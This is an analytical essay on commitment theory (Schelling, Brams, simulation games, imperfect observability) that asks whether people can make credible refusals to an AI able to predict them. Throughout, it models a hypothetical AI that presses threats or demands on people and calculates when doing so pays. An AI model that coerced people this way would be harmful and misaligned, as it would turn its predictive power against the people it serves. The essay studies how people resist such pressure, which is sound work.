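# Can humans make credible commitments to an AI that predicts them better than they predict themselves?

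## What is a credible commitment, and what changes when the other side can predict you?

In game theory and the study of bargaining, someone makes a commitment when they fix their own later action, or attach a penalty to changing it, so that others will expect that action and respond accordingly. A commitment is credible if the other side has good reason to expect its maker to carry it out. Governments make commitments when they sign alliances, and private people make them when they tell a blackmailer that they will never pay. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the subject its modern form in the 1950s. He was thinking of commitments made to other humans, who have to guess at each other's resolve. An AI system with access to everything a person has written may predict that person's resolve much better than other humans can, and possibly better than the person can.

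Suppose someone tells such a system, "I will refuse whatever you threaten," and means it. The AI predicts from years of their messages that they will hold out for an afternoon and then give in, and it acts on that forecast. If the forecast already took the vow into account, making it gains the person nothing.

### Why giving up options can pay

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that bargaining is an exception to the usual rule that more options are better, because if a bargainer is free to give way, the other side will probably wait for him to do so. In the essay's main example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what it is worth to him, so she has no reason to believe him when he says he won't pay more than $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than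 $16,000, and he shows the bet to the seller. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller can work out that he would walk away rather than pay it. The buyer gets the house for $16,000 because the bet makes giving way worse for him than losing the house.

Schelling's advice for making a commitment believable is to "make it true", because a true thing is easier to prove than a false one. A buyer who wants the seller to believe he will not pay more should therefore bind himself not to, for example by making a bet with a third party that he would lose if he paid more. Schelling also points out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

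Four years later, Schelling (1960) stated the idea more generally in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A party commits itself by visibly and irreversibly cutting some of its own payoffs until the announced action is the best one left. If the cut is too small, the party is still tempted to act otherwise and has given up those payoffs for nothing. A cut that nobody sees is equally useless, because it works only by changing what the other side expects. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled having the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, rather than the book itself.

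### Threats, refusals and promises

Three kinds of commitment matter here. A threat is a commitment to harm the other side if it does something, and a promise is a commitment to reward it if it does something. A refusal is a commitment not to give in to its demands.

A threat is awkward because, once it has failed to deter, carrying it out only leaves the threatener worse off. Schelling used the word "threat" only when the threatener would rather not follow through, and called the rest warnings. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat, while telling him that you will call the police is a warning, because you would want to call them anyway.

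The natural defence against a threat is to commit to refusing it before it is made. The threatener then has nothing to gain by making the threat and can only bring about a disaster. Committing to refuse afterwards is too late, because the threatener may already have committed to carrying out the threat.

With promises, the temptation to cheat comes after the other side has delivered. Schelling observed that companies benefit from their legal right to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company without it. The same essay describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly swear to keep quiet. Both want that promise to be binding, but they may find no way to make it so.

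All three can rest on something outside the person or on something inside. The standard example of an outside binding is a driver who rips off the steering wheel in full view of an oncoming car, and from then on needs no courage. Contracts, bets, and agents with fixed instructions also bind a person from outside, though most of them can be undone at some loss. A driver who relies on inner resolve still has the wheel and could swerve, but has decided not to.

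Outside bindings are rarer than the theory might suggest, at least in the field where scholars have applied it most. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the political scientist Reiter (2025) argues that states mostly avoid making it impossible or ruinous to back out of a commitment to go to war, because they want to stay out of the wrong war. Their alliance treaties, for example, are worded loosely enough to let a signatory sit a war out. If that is right, many commitments that look binding really depend on what somebody decides on the day. Individuals have hardly more bindings available, even against themselves. In *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, the historian Fontaine (2024) recounts that by the 1970s Schelling had applied the same tactics to people struggling with their own habits, treating each person as two selves in conflict. A dieter who bets that he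 will keep to his diet is using the house buyer's tactic against his own later self.

### Chicken

The steering wheel example comes from the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. In each cell of the table, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
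| **A goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

*Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (Brams, 2001) gives these numbers only as ranks, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Two cells in the table are equilibria, the ones in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. If both swerve, either driver could go straight and move from 3 to 4. If they crash, either driver could have swerved and moved from 1 to 2. Nothing in the table favours one equilibrium over the other.

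The game has a third equilibrium if we treat the numbers as quantities and let the drivers randomise. In this equilibrium, each driver uses a mixed strategy, choosing between actions at random with set probabilities. If B swerves half the time, A averages 2.5 from swerving (halfway between 3 and 2) and 2.5 from going straight (halfway between 4 and 1), so A has no reason to prefer either. The same holds for B when A swerves half the time. When both drivers do this, they crash one time in four.

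Commitment settles which driver swerves. A Stackelberg leader is the player who fixes a strategy first, knowing that the other will see it and respond in its own interest. If A leads and commits to going straight, B gets 2 by swerving and 1 by going straight, so B swerves and A gets 4. According to *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), this requires that the leader cannot go back on the commitment and that the follower sees it before moving.

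A leader can also commit to a mixed strategy, and sometimes should. In Conitzer's example, the leader gets 1 without commitment and 2 by committing to an action she would otherwise never take. If she commits to taking that action with a probability of 51 per cent and her usual one with 49 per cent, she gets 2.49 on average. The follower's best reply stays the same, and her usual action gives her more against that reply. This works only if the follower knows the probabilities but not which action was drawn. Mixing doesn't help the leader in Chicken, because going straight makes the other driver swerve and is also her best action once he does.

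In one way, Chicken makes it look too easy to commit by announcement alone. If the other driver believes a driver's announcement that she will go straight, he will swerve, so she will want to do what she announced. In Conitzer's example, a bare announcement fails because the follower knows the leader would always gain by going back on it. Someone who has vowed to refuse an AI's demands is in the same position as Conitzer's leader, at least once the AI presses.

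### The demand game

A small numerical game illustrates this. An AI either presses a demand or holds back. A human who has vowed to refuse then either stands firm or yields. Each pair of payoffs lists the AI's first.

| | Human yields | Human stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **AI holds back** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **AI presses** | 4, −4 | −16, −16 |

One assumption of the game is that an AI that presses and is refused goes through with the damage, even though it also loses 16. The AI therefore has a commitment problem too.

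Once the AI has pressed, the human loses 4 by yielding and 16 by resisting, so yielding is better. An AI that foresees this will press. But if the human is resolute, meaning they will carry out the commitment however much they lose by it, the AI would lose 16 by pressing. It therefore holds back, and the human keeps the 4. In Schelling's terms, the human needs a penalty for yielding that is greater than 12, the difference between the two losses. The penalty could be a forfeited bond or, for some people, the shame of giving in. Being resolute leaves the human worse off only if the AI presses anyway, and then by the same 12 units.

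There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the human vows to refuse and the AI holds back. The AI would lose by pressing, and the human loses nothing by making the vow as long as nobody tests it. Game theorists usually discard equilibria of this kind because they reason backward from the last move, where the human would do better to yield. Unless something has changed what the human will do at that point, the only equilibrium left is the one in which the AI presses and the human yields.

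Suppose the AI assigns probability q to the human standing firm. If it presses, it gains 4 if the human yields and loses 16 if the human stands firm, so its expected gain is 4(1 − q) − 16q, or 4 − 20q. This is positive only when q is below 20 per cent. A vow of refusal therefore only has to raise the AI's estimate of q to 20 per cent to remove the expected gain from pressing. The human's own estimate of q does not affect this calculation.

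### Saying, believing and doing

We need to distinguish what a person says they will do, what they believe they will do, and what they will do. Game theorists rarely need to separate the last two. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes a Nash equilibrium as "a complete prediction", in which every player's expectations match what all the players do, including themselves. This excludes a player who is honestly mistaken about their own next move.

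Schelling's 1956 essay imagines a buyer who "feels" firmly resolved, largely because he is convinced that the seller will give in. The seller does give in, and the buyer says afterwards that he was not fooling. Schelling wonders whether the buyer knew what he would have done if the seller had refused, and remarks that "bluffing" is a poor word for this. He does not pursue the question, which is reasonable between two people because the seller has no better view of the buyer's resolve than the buyer does.

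A bluffer is anyone who announces a commitment but will not carry it out, whether or not they know they won't. A sincere bluffer may well do better against a human opponent than a liar would, because they have nothing to hide. Sincerity helps less against an AI that predicts what the person will do. It is still some evidence of follow-through, since people who believe they will stand firm presumably do so more often than people who know they won't. But the AI can weigh that belief along with all its other evidence about the person, including whether they kept earlier commitments.

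Some people make the opposite mistake, expecting to give in when they would in fact refuse. A good predictor would foresee the refusal even though they don't claim they would refuse, and in the demand game it would not make the demand.

These cases cause trouble for a definition that otherwise looks sensible. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 post by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving advanced AI, defines commitment ability as the ability to get others to hold a model of one's future behaviour that matches one's self-model or genuine intentions. The post acknowledges that self-models can be wrong, but assumes that the error will ideally be too small to affect the bargaining. It is about commitment between AI systems and mostly leaves aside commitments between AIs and humans, so its definition was not written for the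 case considered here.

The person from the opening thinks they are 95 per cent likely to stand firm, while the AI correctly puts the chance at 10 per cent. Under the 2020 definition, they would show commitment ability by raising the AI's estimate to 95 per cent, which would make an accurate forecast worse. If they succeeded, they would have bluffed without knowing it. If they failed, this would count as a failure to communicate under the definition, even though the AI had understood them. For someone who expects to give in but would actually stand firm, bringing the AI's model into line with their own would invite a demand that the AI would otherwise have held back. In both cases, the person's estimate and the AI's fall on opposite sides of the 20 per cent line, so adopting the person's mistaken estimate would reverse what the AI does.

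A definition of commitment has to refer to the act if it is to hold when the other side predicts a person better than they predict themselves. The ability to commit would then be the ability to ensure that one will do a certain thing, and that the other side expects it because one will. Between people, much of the difficulty is in showing resolve, which the other side cannot see. A good predictor removes much of that difficulty, but the person still has to ensure that they will act. Schelling had already observed that a player in a game of pure conflict wants to avoid being found out, whereas a player in a game that mixes conflict with common interest wants the other side to know the truth about their behaviour, provided they have really managed to constrain it.

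A system can predict people better than they predict themselves and still predict them poorly. A forecaster who is right 60 times in 100 beats one who is right 55 times, but neither would be much use in the demand game. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, by Brams and Kilgour, likewise treats prediction as a matter of degree, with a predictor who is right with some probability above one half. Skill also varies from one kind of act to another. A system that handles someone's correspondence has seen them answer letters, so it may know better than they do whether they will answer one tonight, yet have very little idea what they would do if it threatened their family. How accurately machines can now forecast individual people is an empirical question, and an average score over ordinary behaviour does not settle it for a vow of refusal. Such a vow is tested rarely and under pressure,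 and the person making it may never have been in that position either.

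## Does a perfect predictor make human commitments stronger or weaker?

Suppose for now that the AI's forecasts of a person are never wrong. Perfect prediction strengthens the commitments that people will keep and makes the rest worthless, because the AI can tell them apart. In some games, though, the AI would do better if it could not predict the human at all.

### The paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams showed in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983) that an all-knowing player can do worse than a human opponent in Chicken. Suppose the outcomes for each driver are ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and the human knows that her opponent will foresee her choice. If she swerves, the opponent will go straight and she gets 2. If she goes straight, the opponent can only swerve, for 2, or crash, for 1. It will swerve, which gives her 4, so she does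 better by going straight.

Chicken is one of six games with this property among the 78 that Brams and Kilgour count. In each of the 78, two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst without ties. The six paradoxical games all have two equilibria in which neither player randomises. The game doesn't determine which one the players will reach, but if one player is known to foresee the other's choice, the predicted player can pick the equilibrium she prefers.

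This works only if the human knows that her opponent can predict her. A driver who doesn't know might swerve out of caution, and the opponent would foresee that and go straight. The driver also has to go straight when the time comes. If she plans to but will lose her nerve, a perfect predictor foresees the swerve, and the plan gains her nothing.

The predictor must also have a reason to respond differently to different forecasts. In *Belief in God*, Brams (1982) describes a game in which God decides whether to reveal himself and a person decides whether to believe in him. God prefers to stay hidden whatever the person does, so foreseeing the person's choice doesn't help him. He stays hidden and the person doesn't believe, though both would have preferred that God reveal himself and the person believe. If instead the person could foresee God's choice, and God knew it, God would reveal himself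 and both would be better off. Brams points out that making one player omniscient is equivalent to having the other move first.

A human commitment can deter the AI only if the AI loses by pressing someone who stands firm. The demand game meets this condition because the AI loses 16 when it does so. If it gained even a little instead, it would press everybody, however firm they were.

### Can the predictor escape?

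Brams proposed a way out for the all-knowing player, which he later developed into what he calls the theory of moves. He lets the players go on moving after their first choices. Suppose the predictor has swerved and the human has gone straight. The predictor can now go straight as well. The human then faces a crash unless she swerves, and since she prefers 2 to 1, she does, leaving the predictor with 4. Under the same rules, two drivers who have both swerved will not change course. If either went straight, the other would too, and the first would have to back down and end up with 2 instead of 3.

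Further moves help the predictor only against a human who will change course under pressure. A driver who has thrown away her steering wheel has no moves left, and in effect a resolute driver has none either, since she will go straight whatever the predictor does next. Further moves therefore expose a bluffer who got as far as the first move but leave the resolute driver's advantage intact.

Letting the players keep moving does not always solve the predictor's problem. In *Superior Beings* (2007), the second edition of the book that contains the 1983 chapter, Brams discusses a second paradox of omniscience that further moves may not resolve. *Game theory and omniscience*, by the philosopher Jeff Jordan (2023), argues against Brams that even the original paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses once without seeing the other's choice. They disagree less than it sounds,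 because Brams escapes the paradox by changing the rules of the game. Jordan concludes that omniscience is an asset in some games and a liability in others.

Brams counts a game as paradoxical when the predictor ends up with a lower-ranked outcome than the human does. We can't tell from this whether foresight made the predictor worse off, since in Chicken, for example, it might have swerved anyway. To find out, we have to compare the same game with and without prediction.

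### Simulation games

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) compares an ordinary two-player game with a "simulation game", in which one player has the extra option of paying a cost c to learn what the other will do and then making the best reply. The predicted player does not know whether the other has used this option. The cost can also be negative, which means someone is subsidising the prediction.

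Looking is worth paying for only if it might change what the predictor does. Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information as the predictor's average payoff when it sees each action before replying, minus the most it could average without looking. If the predicted player takes action b with probability π(b), and u(a, b) is what the predictor gets by replying with a, the value is

Σ π(b) · max u(a, b) − max Σ π(b) · u(a, b),

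where the sums run over the predicted player's actions and each maximum is over the predictor's replies.

In the demand game, suppose the AI puts the chance that a person will stand firm at 10 per cent. If it presses without knowing what the person will do, it gains 2 on average. If it finds out first, it can press only when the person is going to yield, and it gains 4 in 90 per cent of cases, or 3.6 on average. The information is therefore worth 1.6. Its value is highest, at 3.2, when the chance of standing firm is 20 per cent, because without the information the AI would then be indifferent between pressing and not pressing. The information is worth nothing if the AI is already certain what the person will do.

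We can also read these percentages as the shares of resolute people and bluffers in a population. The table compares an AI that cannot tell the two groups apart with one that can, and leaves out any resources the second AI uses to do so.

| Share of resolute people | Can the AI tell them apart? | AI's average payoff | Each resolute person | Each bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 2 | −16 | −4 |
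| 10% | Yes | 3.6 | 0 | −4 |
| 30% | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | Yes | 2.8 | 0 | −4 |

When resolute people are rare, prediction saves them from a disaster and makes no difference to bluffers. When resolute people are common, an AI that cannot tell them from bluffers leaves everyone alone, and prediction takes this protection away from the bluffers.

The AI gains from prediction in both cases because the table holds the share of resolute people constant. This seems to contradict Brams, but the paradox of omniscience depends on people being able to adjust to being predicted. If people can become resolute and know that the AI will see it, each has a reason to do so. Once they all have, the AI gets nothing from any of them, whereas it averaged 2 in the first row of the table.

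Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this. If someone subsidises prediction, predicting beats every other option, so the predictor always does it. The predicted player then knows that the predictor will make its best reply to whatever she does, and she chooses the action that leaves her best off after that reply. This makes her the Stackelberg leader, as if she had moved first and the predictor had seen her move. If prediction is expensive enough, the predictor never predicts, and the players play the original game.

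If an AI already has years of someone's messages and forecasts what they want in order to be useful to them, one more forecast probably takes very little extra work. Such an AI may therefore be close to the subsidised case.

### The Commitment Game

The clearest example is Kovařík and colleagues' Commitment Game. In the version below, the AI is the predictor and picks the row, and the human picks the column. The AI's payoff is listed first.

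| | Human plays L | Human plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **AI plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

L always gives the human one unit more than R. If the AI plays U, she gets 3 from L and 2 from R, and if it plays D, she gets 1 from L and 0 from R. Without prediction, the AI can work out that she will play L, so it plays D and gets 2, while she gets 1.

Now suppose someone subsidises prediction, so that the AI always looks. If the human is going to play L, the AI foresees this and plays D, which gives her 1. If she is going to play R, the AI plays U, because that gives it 1 rather than 0, and she gets 2. She therefore plays R, so prediction has doubled her payoff and halved the AI's.

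She gains only if she actually plays R, which is worse for her than L whatever the AI does. By the time she acts, the AI has already made its forecast and picked U, so switching to L would give her 3 instead of 2. But if she would switch, the AI will have predicted that and picked D, and she gets 1. Announcing R or sincerely meaning to play it makes no difference. Game theory does not answer whether people can make themselves act against their interest in this way.

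A refusal in the demand game is easier to keep than a commitment in the Commitment Game, where a resolute person has to give up one unit every time she plays. In the demand game, she loses nothing by being resolute as long as the prediction is perfect, because the AI never presses her. Promises are like the Commitment Game because someone who promises a reward has to hand it over whenever the promise works, while a successful threat or refusal never has to be carried out.

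The AI can't reliably protect itself by choosing not to look. When prediction is free, the old result, in which the AI gets 2 and the human gets 1, is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If there is any chance that the human will play R by mistake, the AI does better by looking than by playing D blindly, and once it looks, the human does better by playing R. Subsidised prediction removes the old equilibrium completely. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that the ability to simulate can hurt the player who has it, even if using it is voluntary. The AI would have to bind itself not to look, which is itself a commitment problem.

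The outcome changes little if looking slightly reduces the AI's payoff. If the reduction is 0.2, for example, there is an equilibrium in which the AI looks half the time and otherwise plays U, while the human plays R nine times in ten. Her average payoff is still 2, and the AI's is 0.9.

The effect on the predictor in Chicken depends on what would have happened without prediction. Subsidised prediction leaves only the equilibrium in which the human goes straight and the AI swerves. According to Kovařík and colleagues, this can be bad, neutral or good for the predictor. They reason that the mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise, is worse for both than either of the others, so a predictor who would otherwise have ended up there benefits. That is true of some related games, such as the one in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings, but not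 of Chicken with the usual ranking of outcomes. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, each driver averages 2.5 when both randomise, which is more than the 2 that a driver gets by swerving alone. Prediction in Chicken therefore either makes the AI worse off or leaves its payoff unchanged.

### When prediction helps the AI, or both sides, or neither

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so being predicted can only hurt. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which a guesser and another player each pick a whole number from 1 to N. The guesser wins 1 from the other player if the numbers match and loses 1 otherwise. When N is 10, a guesser without foresight loses 0.8 per round on average, while a perfect predictor wins every round. The other player has no useful commitment to make, because they lose with any number the guesser knows in advance.

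Both sides can gain when only a lack of trust prevents a deal. In the paper's Trust Game, Alice is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to defect, which means pretending to malfunction and taking the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and walks away, so neither earns anything. Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the AI will do.

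This creates a new equilibrium, in which Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time and Alice simulates it five times in six, trusting it blindly otherwise. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her the same amount on average, because it prevents a $100,000 loss in 7 per cent of cases. Defecting earns Bobble $150,000 in the one case in six when Alice does not simulate, which averages $25,000, the same as it earns by cooperating. So neither has a reason to change. Compared with walking away, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

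Lowering the price of simulation, short of making it free, would not lead Alice to simulate more often. At $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, since that keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but Bobble would defect only 1 per cent of the time. The bad equilibrium would also remain, because being predictable helps Bobble earn trust only if Alice thinks simulating is worth the price. At the original price of $7,000, she does best to walk away without simulating if she expects Bobble to defect more than 72 per cent of the time. At $1,000, the threshold is 96 per cent.

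A human who wants an AI to rely on a promise is in the same position as Bobble and the prisoner in Schelling's example. A kidnapper who could foresee that the prisoner would stay silent would release him, and both would be better off.

The human's own payoffs do not determine whether the AI gains or loses from such a commitment. Brams and Kilgour model the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme as a game in which Iran decides whether to develop weapons and Israel decides whether to attack. Iran would rather develop them whatever Israel does, but if it expects Israel to foresee this and attack, it does better to refrain. Iran ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the human in the Commitment Game, but the two predictors want different things. Israel's favourite outcome is that Iran refrains and there is no attack, so it gains when Iran gives up developing weapons. The AI most wants the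 human to play L, so it loses when she gives L up.

Prediction hurts both sides when cooperation depends on keeping something private. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who could start a business together and earn 100 each. One of them would put her profit in an account with a four-letter password. Her partner could try to guess it and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. Without prediction, he doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If he can easily predict her password, he will steal the money. She knows this and turns down the business, so neither earns the 100.

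The same paper combines the problems of trust and privacy in one game. Bob can offer Alice either an honest project like this one or a guessing game rigged in his favour. If Alice cannot predict him, she expects the rigged game and stays out. If she can predict him for free, she would also predict his password, so he stays out. If predicting him costs 101, it is worth paying to avoid the rigged game, where each of them has 150 at stake, but not to steal an extra 100. The honest project then goes ahead almost every time, and on average Alice gets about 100 and Bob gets 75. A person dealing with an AI may similarly want it to be able to predict that she will keep her promises, but not her passwords or the highest price she would pay.

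### Putting a human in the predicted player's place

Kovařík and colleagues are thinking of people predicting AI systems, because software has source code that somebody else can run. Their mathematics does not depend on which player is human, but some of their assumptions are harder to meet when the AI is predicting the human. They assume that the simulation is perfectly reliable and reveals even how the other player's coin tosses will come out. They also warn that the other party might supply fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. A person has no code to share, so the AI has to build its model of her from what she has said and done. She can also change her mind after the AI has made its forecast, which a perfect predictor would have foreseen but a real one might not.

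Even if the forecasts are perfect, the human gains by leading only if the AI also makes its best reply to what it predicts. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a predictor who learns what the other player will do always does this, and they acknowledge that the assumption limits how widely their results apply. In the Commitment Game, the AI sees that the human will play R and settles for 1, because the alternative is 0. If the AI had a fixed policy of playing D whatever it predicted, she would get 0 from R and 1 from L. She would then go back to playing L, and the AI would get 2 again.

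## What if the prediction is imperfect, or the human acts at random?

Real forecasts of people are sometimes wrong, so an AI that relies on them will press some people who never give in and leave alone some who would have given in. In the demand game, the AI presses only if it puts the chance of facing a resolute person below 20 per cent. Whether its estimate for a given person falls below that threshold depends partly on its mistakes.

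### The demand game with errors

Suppose the AI classifies each person as either resolute or a bluffer, and is right with probability p for both types. At p = 0.5 it does no better than chance, and at p = 1 it is always right. It also knows what share of people are resolute, and combines that share with its classification to judge how likely a person is to be resolute.

Take a population in which 30 per cent are resolute. Without any readings, the AI presses nobody, because 30 is above 20. With readings, the people it takes for bluffers consist of real bluffers, who make up 0.7p of the population, and resolute people it has misread, who make up 0.3(1 − p). The chance that one of them is resolute is

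0.3(1 − p) / [0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p],

which drops below 20 per cent once p exceeds about 0.63. A less accurate AI has no use for its readings and leaves everyone alone. A more accurate one presses everybody it takes for a bluffer. Real bluffers then lose 4p on average, and resolute people lose 16(1 − p), because they lose 16 whenever the AI misreads them.

If only 10 per cent of people are resolute, an AI without readings presses everyone. An AI with readings holds back from those it reads as resolute only if p exceeds about 0.69. Above that, it again presses those it reads as bluffers, so the same two formulas apply. The table lists the average losses.

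| Accuracy (p) | Resolute person, 30% resolute | Bluffer, 30% resolute | Resolute person, 10% resolute | Bluffer, 10% resolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.65 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.80 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.90 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the first population, resolute people are safe from a very poor predictor and from a perfect one. Their average loss jumps from 0 to almost 6 when p passes 0.63, and they do worse than bluffers until p reaches 0.8. So resolute people can lose the most to a moderately accurate predictor. At p = 0.65, the AI gains only 0.14 per person on average while people lose 3.5, because nearly one in five of those it presses stand firm, and then both sides lose 16.

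In the second population, resolute people lose the full 16 until the AI becomes accurate enough to spare most of them. Bluffers also gain a little then, because the AI mistakes some of them for resolute people.

The numbers are only an illustration. A real system would probably give each person a probability rather than one of two labels, and it might misread resolute people more or less often than bluffers. This AI would do better to misread resolute people less often, because it loses 16 when it presses one and only misses a gain of 4 when it spares a bluffer.

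The 0.8 threshold matters more if people can choose whether to be resolute or to bluff. Below it, people facing an AI that acts on its readings do better as bluffers, so they stop being resolute. Once few enough resolute people are left, the AI presses everyone. Above 0.8, people do better being resolute as long as the AI presses only those it takes for bluffers. More people then become resolute, until the AI no longer gains by pressing anyone. This happens when the resolute share reaches p/(4 − 3p), which is 69 per cent at p = 0.9 and 96 per cent at p = 0.99. The remaining bluffers are then safe too, because the AI is too likely to be wrong when it takes someone for a bluffer.

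### Slight errors and the advantage of moving first

A perfect predictor puts the human in the position of moving first, but a nearly perfect one may not give her the same advantage. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight error in observing the first move can eliminate the first mover's advantage.

The Commitment Game shows why. A perfect predictor answers R with U and L with D, so the human plays R, although L would give her one unit more whatever the AI plays. Now suppose that the AI misreads her one time in a hundred, and that both sides assume she will play R. If the AI reads L, it concludes that the reading is wrong and still plays U. But then she can switch to L and get 3, so she will not reliably play R. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomises, she plays L and the AI plays D, just as if it could not predict her.

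Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that this result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which the players randomise and the leader keeps most of her advantage. In the Commitment Game with a 10 per cent error rate, the human plays R about 95 per cent of the time. When the AI predicts R, it plays U. When it predicts L, it plays D five times in eight. Because she sometimes plays L, the AI has reason to act on a prediction of L, and that gives her a reason to play R most of the time. She averages 1.875, compared with 2 against a perfect predictor and 1 against an AI that cannot predict her. This equilibrium exists only if the AI is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

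Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players select among equilibria picks the one that favours the leader. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that, except for special combinations of payoffs, a game with small errors always has an equilibrium close to one that backward reasoning selects in the error-free game. By contrast, Schlag and Oechssler (2000) find that under many models of learning and evolution the leader can lose her advantage, and that this is often the only stable outcome.

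Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this on students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure. Each leader wrote down a choice and stuck it inside an open envelope. The experimenters then wrote a signal of that choice on the outside, which was wrong either 1 or 10 per cent of the time, and closed the envelope before a follower received it. With 1 per cent error, 13 of the 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 per cent error, the number rose from 7 to 14 of 20, and in a longer session 9 of 11 leaders were committing by the end. This worked because the followers mostly trusted the signal. They saw the signal for a committed leader 212 times, and played as if she had committed all but 16 times.

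An AI might not trust a reading of "resolute". In the demand game, an AI that is certain everyone yields will dismiss any such reading as a mistake and press, and the rare person who is resolute will lose 16. But the AI has to be very sure that everyone yields. If its readings are right 90 per cent of the time, it should heed a reading of "resolute" when more than 2.7 per cent of people are resolute. At 99 per cent accuracy, the threshold falls to about 0.25 per cent. A few stubborn people whom the AI knows about can therefore protect others who become resolute later.

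### When a change of mind might show

Bagwell's human could switch to L because the AI would not believe its own reading. Someone who expects others to notice a change of mind and act on it has less reason to switch. Halpern and Pass (2018) model this expectation in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. Normally, a player who considers switching strategies takes the other players' choices as fixed, but a translucent player believes that the others may find out about the switch and respond to it.

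In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. A firm gets a small reward for suing and a large penalty if it is sued, so in the standard analysis both sue. But each firm must discuss the decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. Suppose the reward is 1, the penalty is 20 and the chance of a leak is 10 per cent. If a firm expects its rival to sue on learning of its plans, deciding to sue brings a reward of 1 but an average penalty of 2, so neither firm sues.

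In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) apply the idea to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can give up an amount c so that the other gains a larger amount b. Suppose a player who means to cooperate thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. He also thinks that if he defects instead, the other will notice with probability α and defect too. He expects βb − c from cooperating and (1 − α)βb from defecting, so he cooperates if αβb > c. If b is ten times c and β is one half, α has to be above 20 per cent.

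These beliefs need not be true. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. If an AI reads people well, the same belief about it could be roughly correct. Someone who thinks the AI would notice them preparing to give in and would press them because of it has a good reason not to prepare.

Translucency may keep a person resolved while the AI is deciding whether to make a demand, but it gives them no reason to refuse once the demand is made. Capraro and Halpern discuss an experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which 63 per cent of people defected when they did not know the other player's choice, and about 90 per cent when they knew it. Their explanation is that a player who already knows the other's choice no longer has to worry about influencing it. A person who has just received the AI's demand is in the same position.

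### Leaving something to chance

So far, any uncertainty about what a person will do has come from the AI's errors. A person can also create uncertainty on purpose, by letting a random device decide. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling worked out how likely a threat has to be in order to deter. Suppose the other side gains 1 by defying the threat if the threatener does nothing, and loses X if she carries it out. If she will carry it out with probability π, defiance gains the other side (1 − π) − πX on average. This is negative when

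π > 1/(1 + X).

In the demand game, the AI stands to gain 4 or lose 16, so X is 4 and the formula gives the 20 per cent line again. The human could therefore deter the AI with a device that forces her to stand firm a quarter of the time and lets her yield otherwise. Schelling's main reason for scaling down a threat was that it might fail. If the AI presses anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged her, the human loses 7 on average, instead of the 16 she would lose if she always stood firm.

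This works only if the AI cannot foresee what the device will select. If it could, it would press in the three-quarters of cases where she will yield. Acting on a whim probably won't work, since a good enough predictor might foresee that too. A physical source of randomness is safer because her messages and habits give no information about the result.

Even a perfect random device hides only the result from the AI. The AI can still learn the odds, either by predicting from what it knows of the human how she would set them, or by inspecting the device. In this case she wants the AI to know the odds, because they deter it.

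The AI can also predict whether she will obey the device. If the draw comes up "stand firm" after the AI has pressed, she still loses 12 more by obeying than by yielding. If the device has a one in four chance of telling her to stand firm, and she would obey only half the time, her chance of standing firm is one in eight, and the AI should press her. Randomising reduces how often she has to act against her interest, but it doesn't help her do so when the draw requires it.

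Schelling avoids this difficulty with what he calls "the threat that leaves something to chance". Normally, someone who says she may carry out a threat admits that she still has a choice, and the other side can guess that she would rather not carry it out. In Schelling's version, the final decision is partly outside her control, so she can truthfully say, "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

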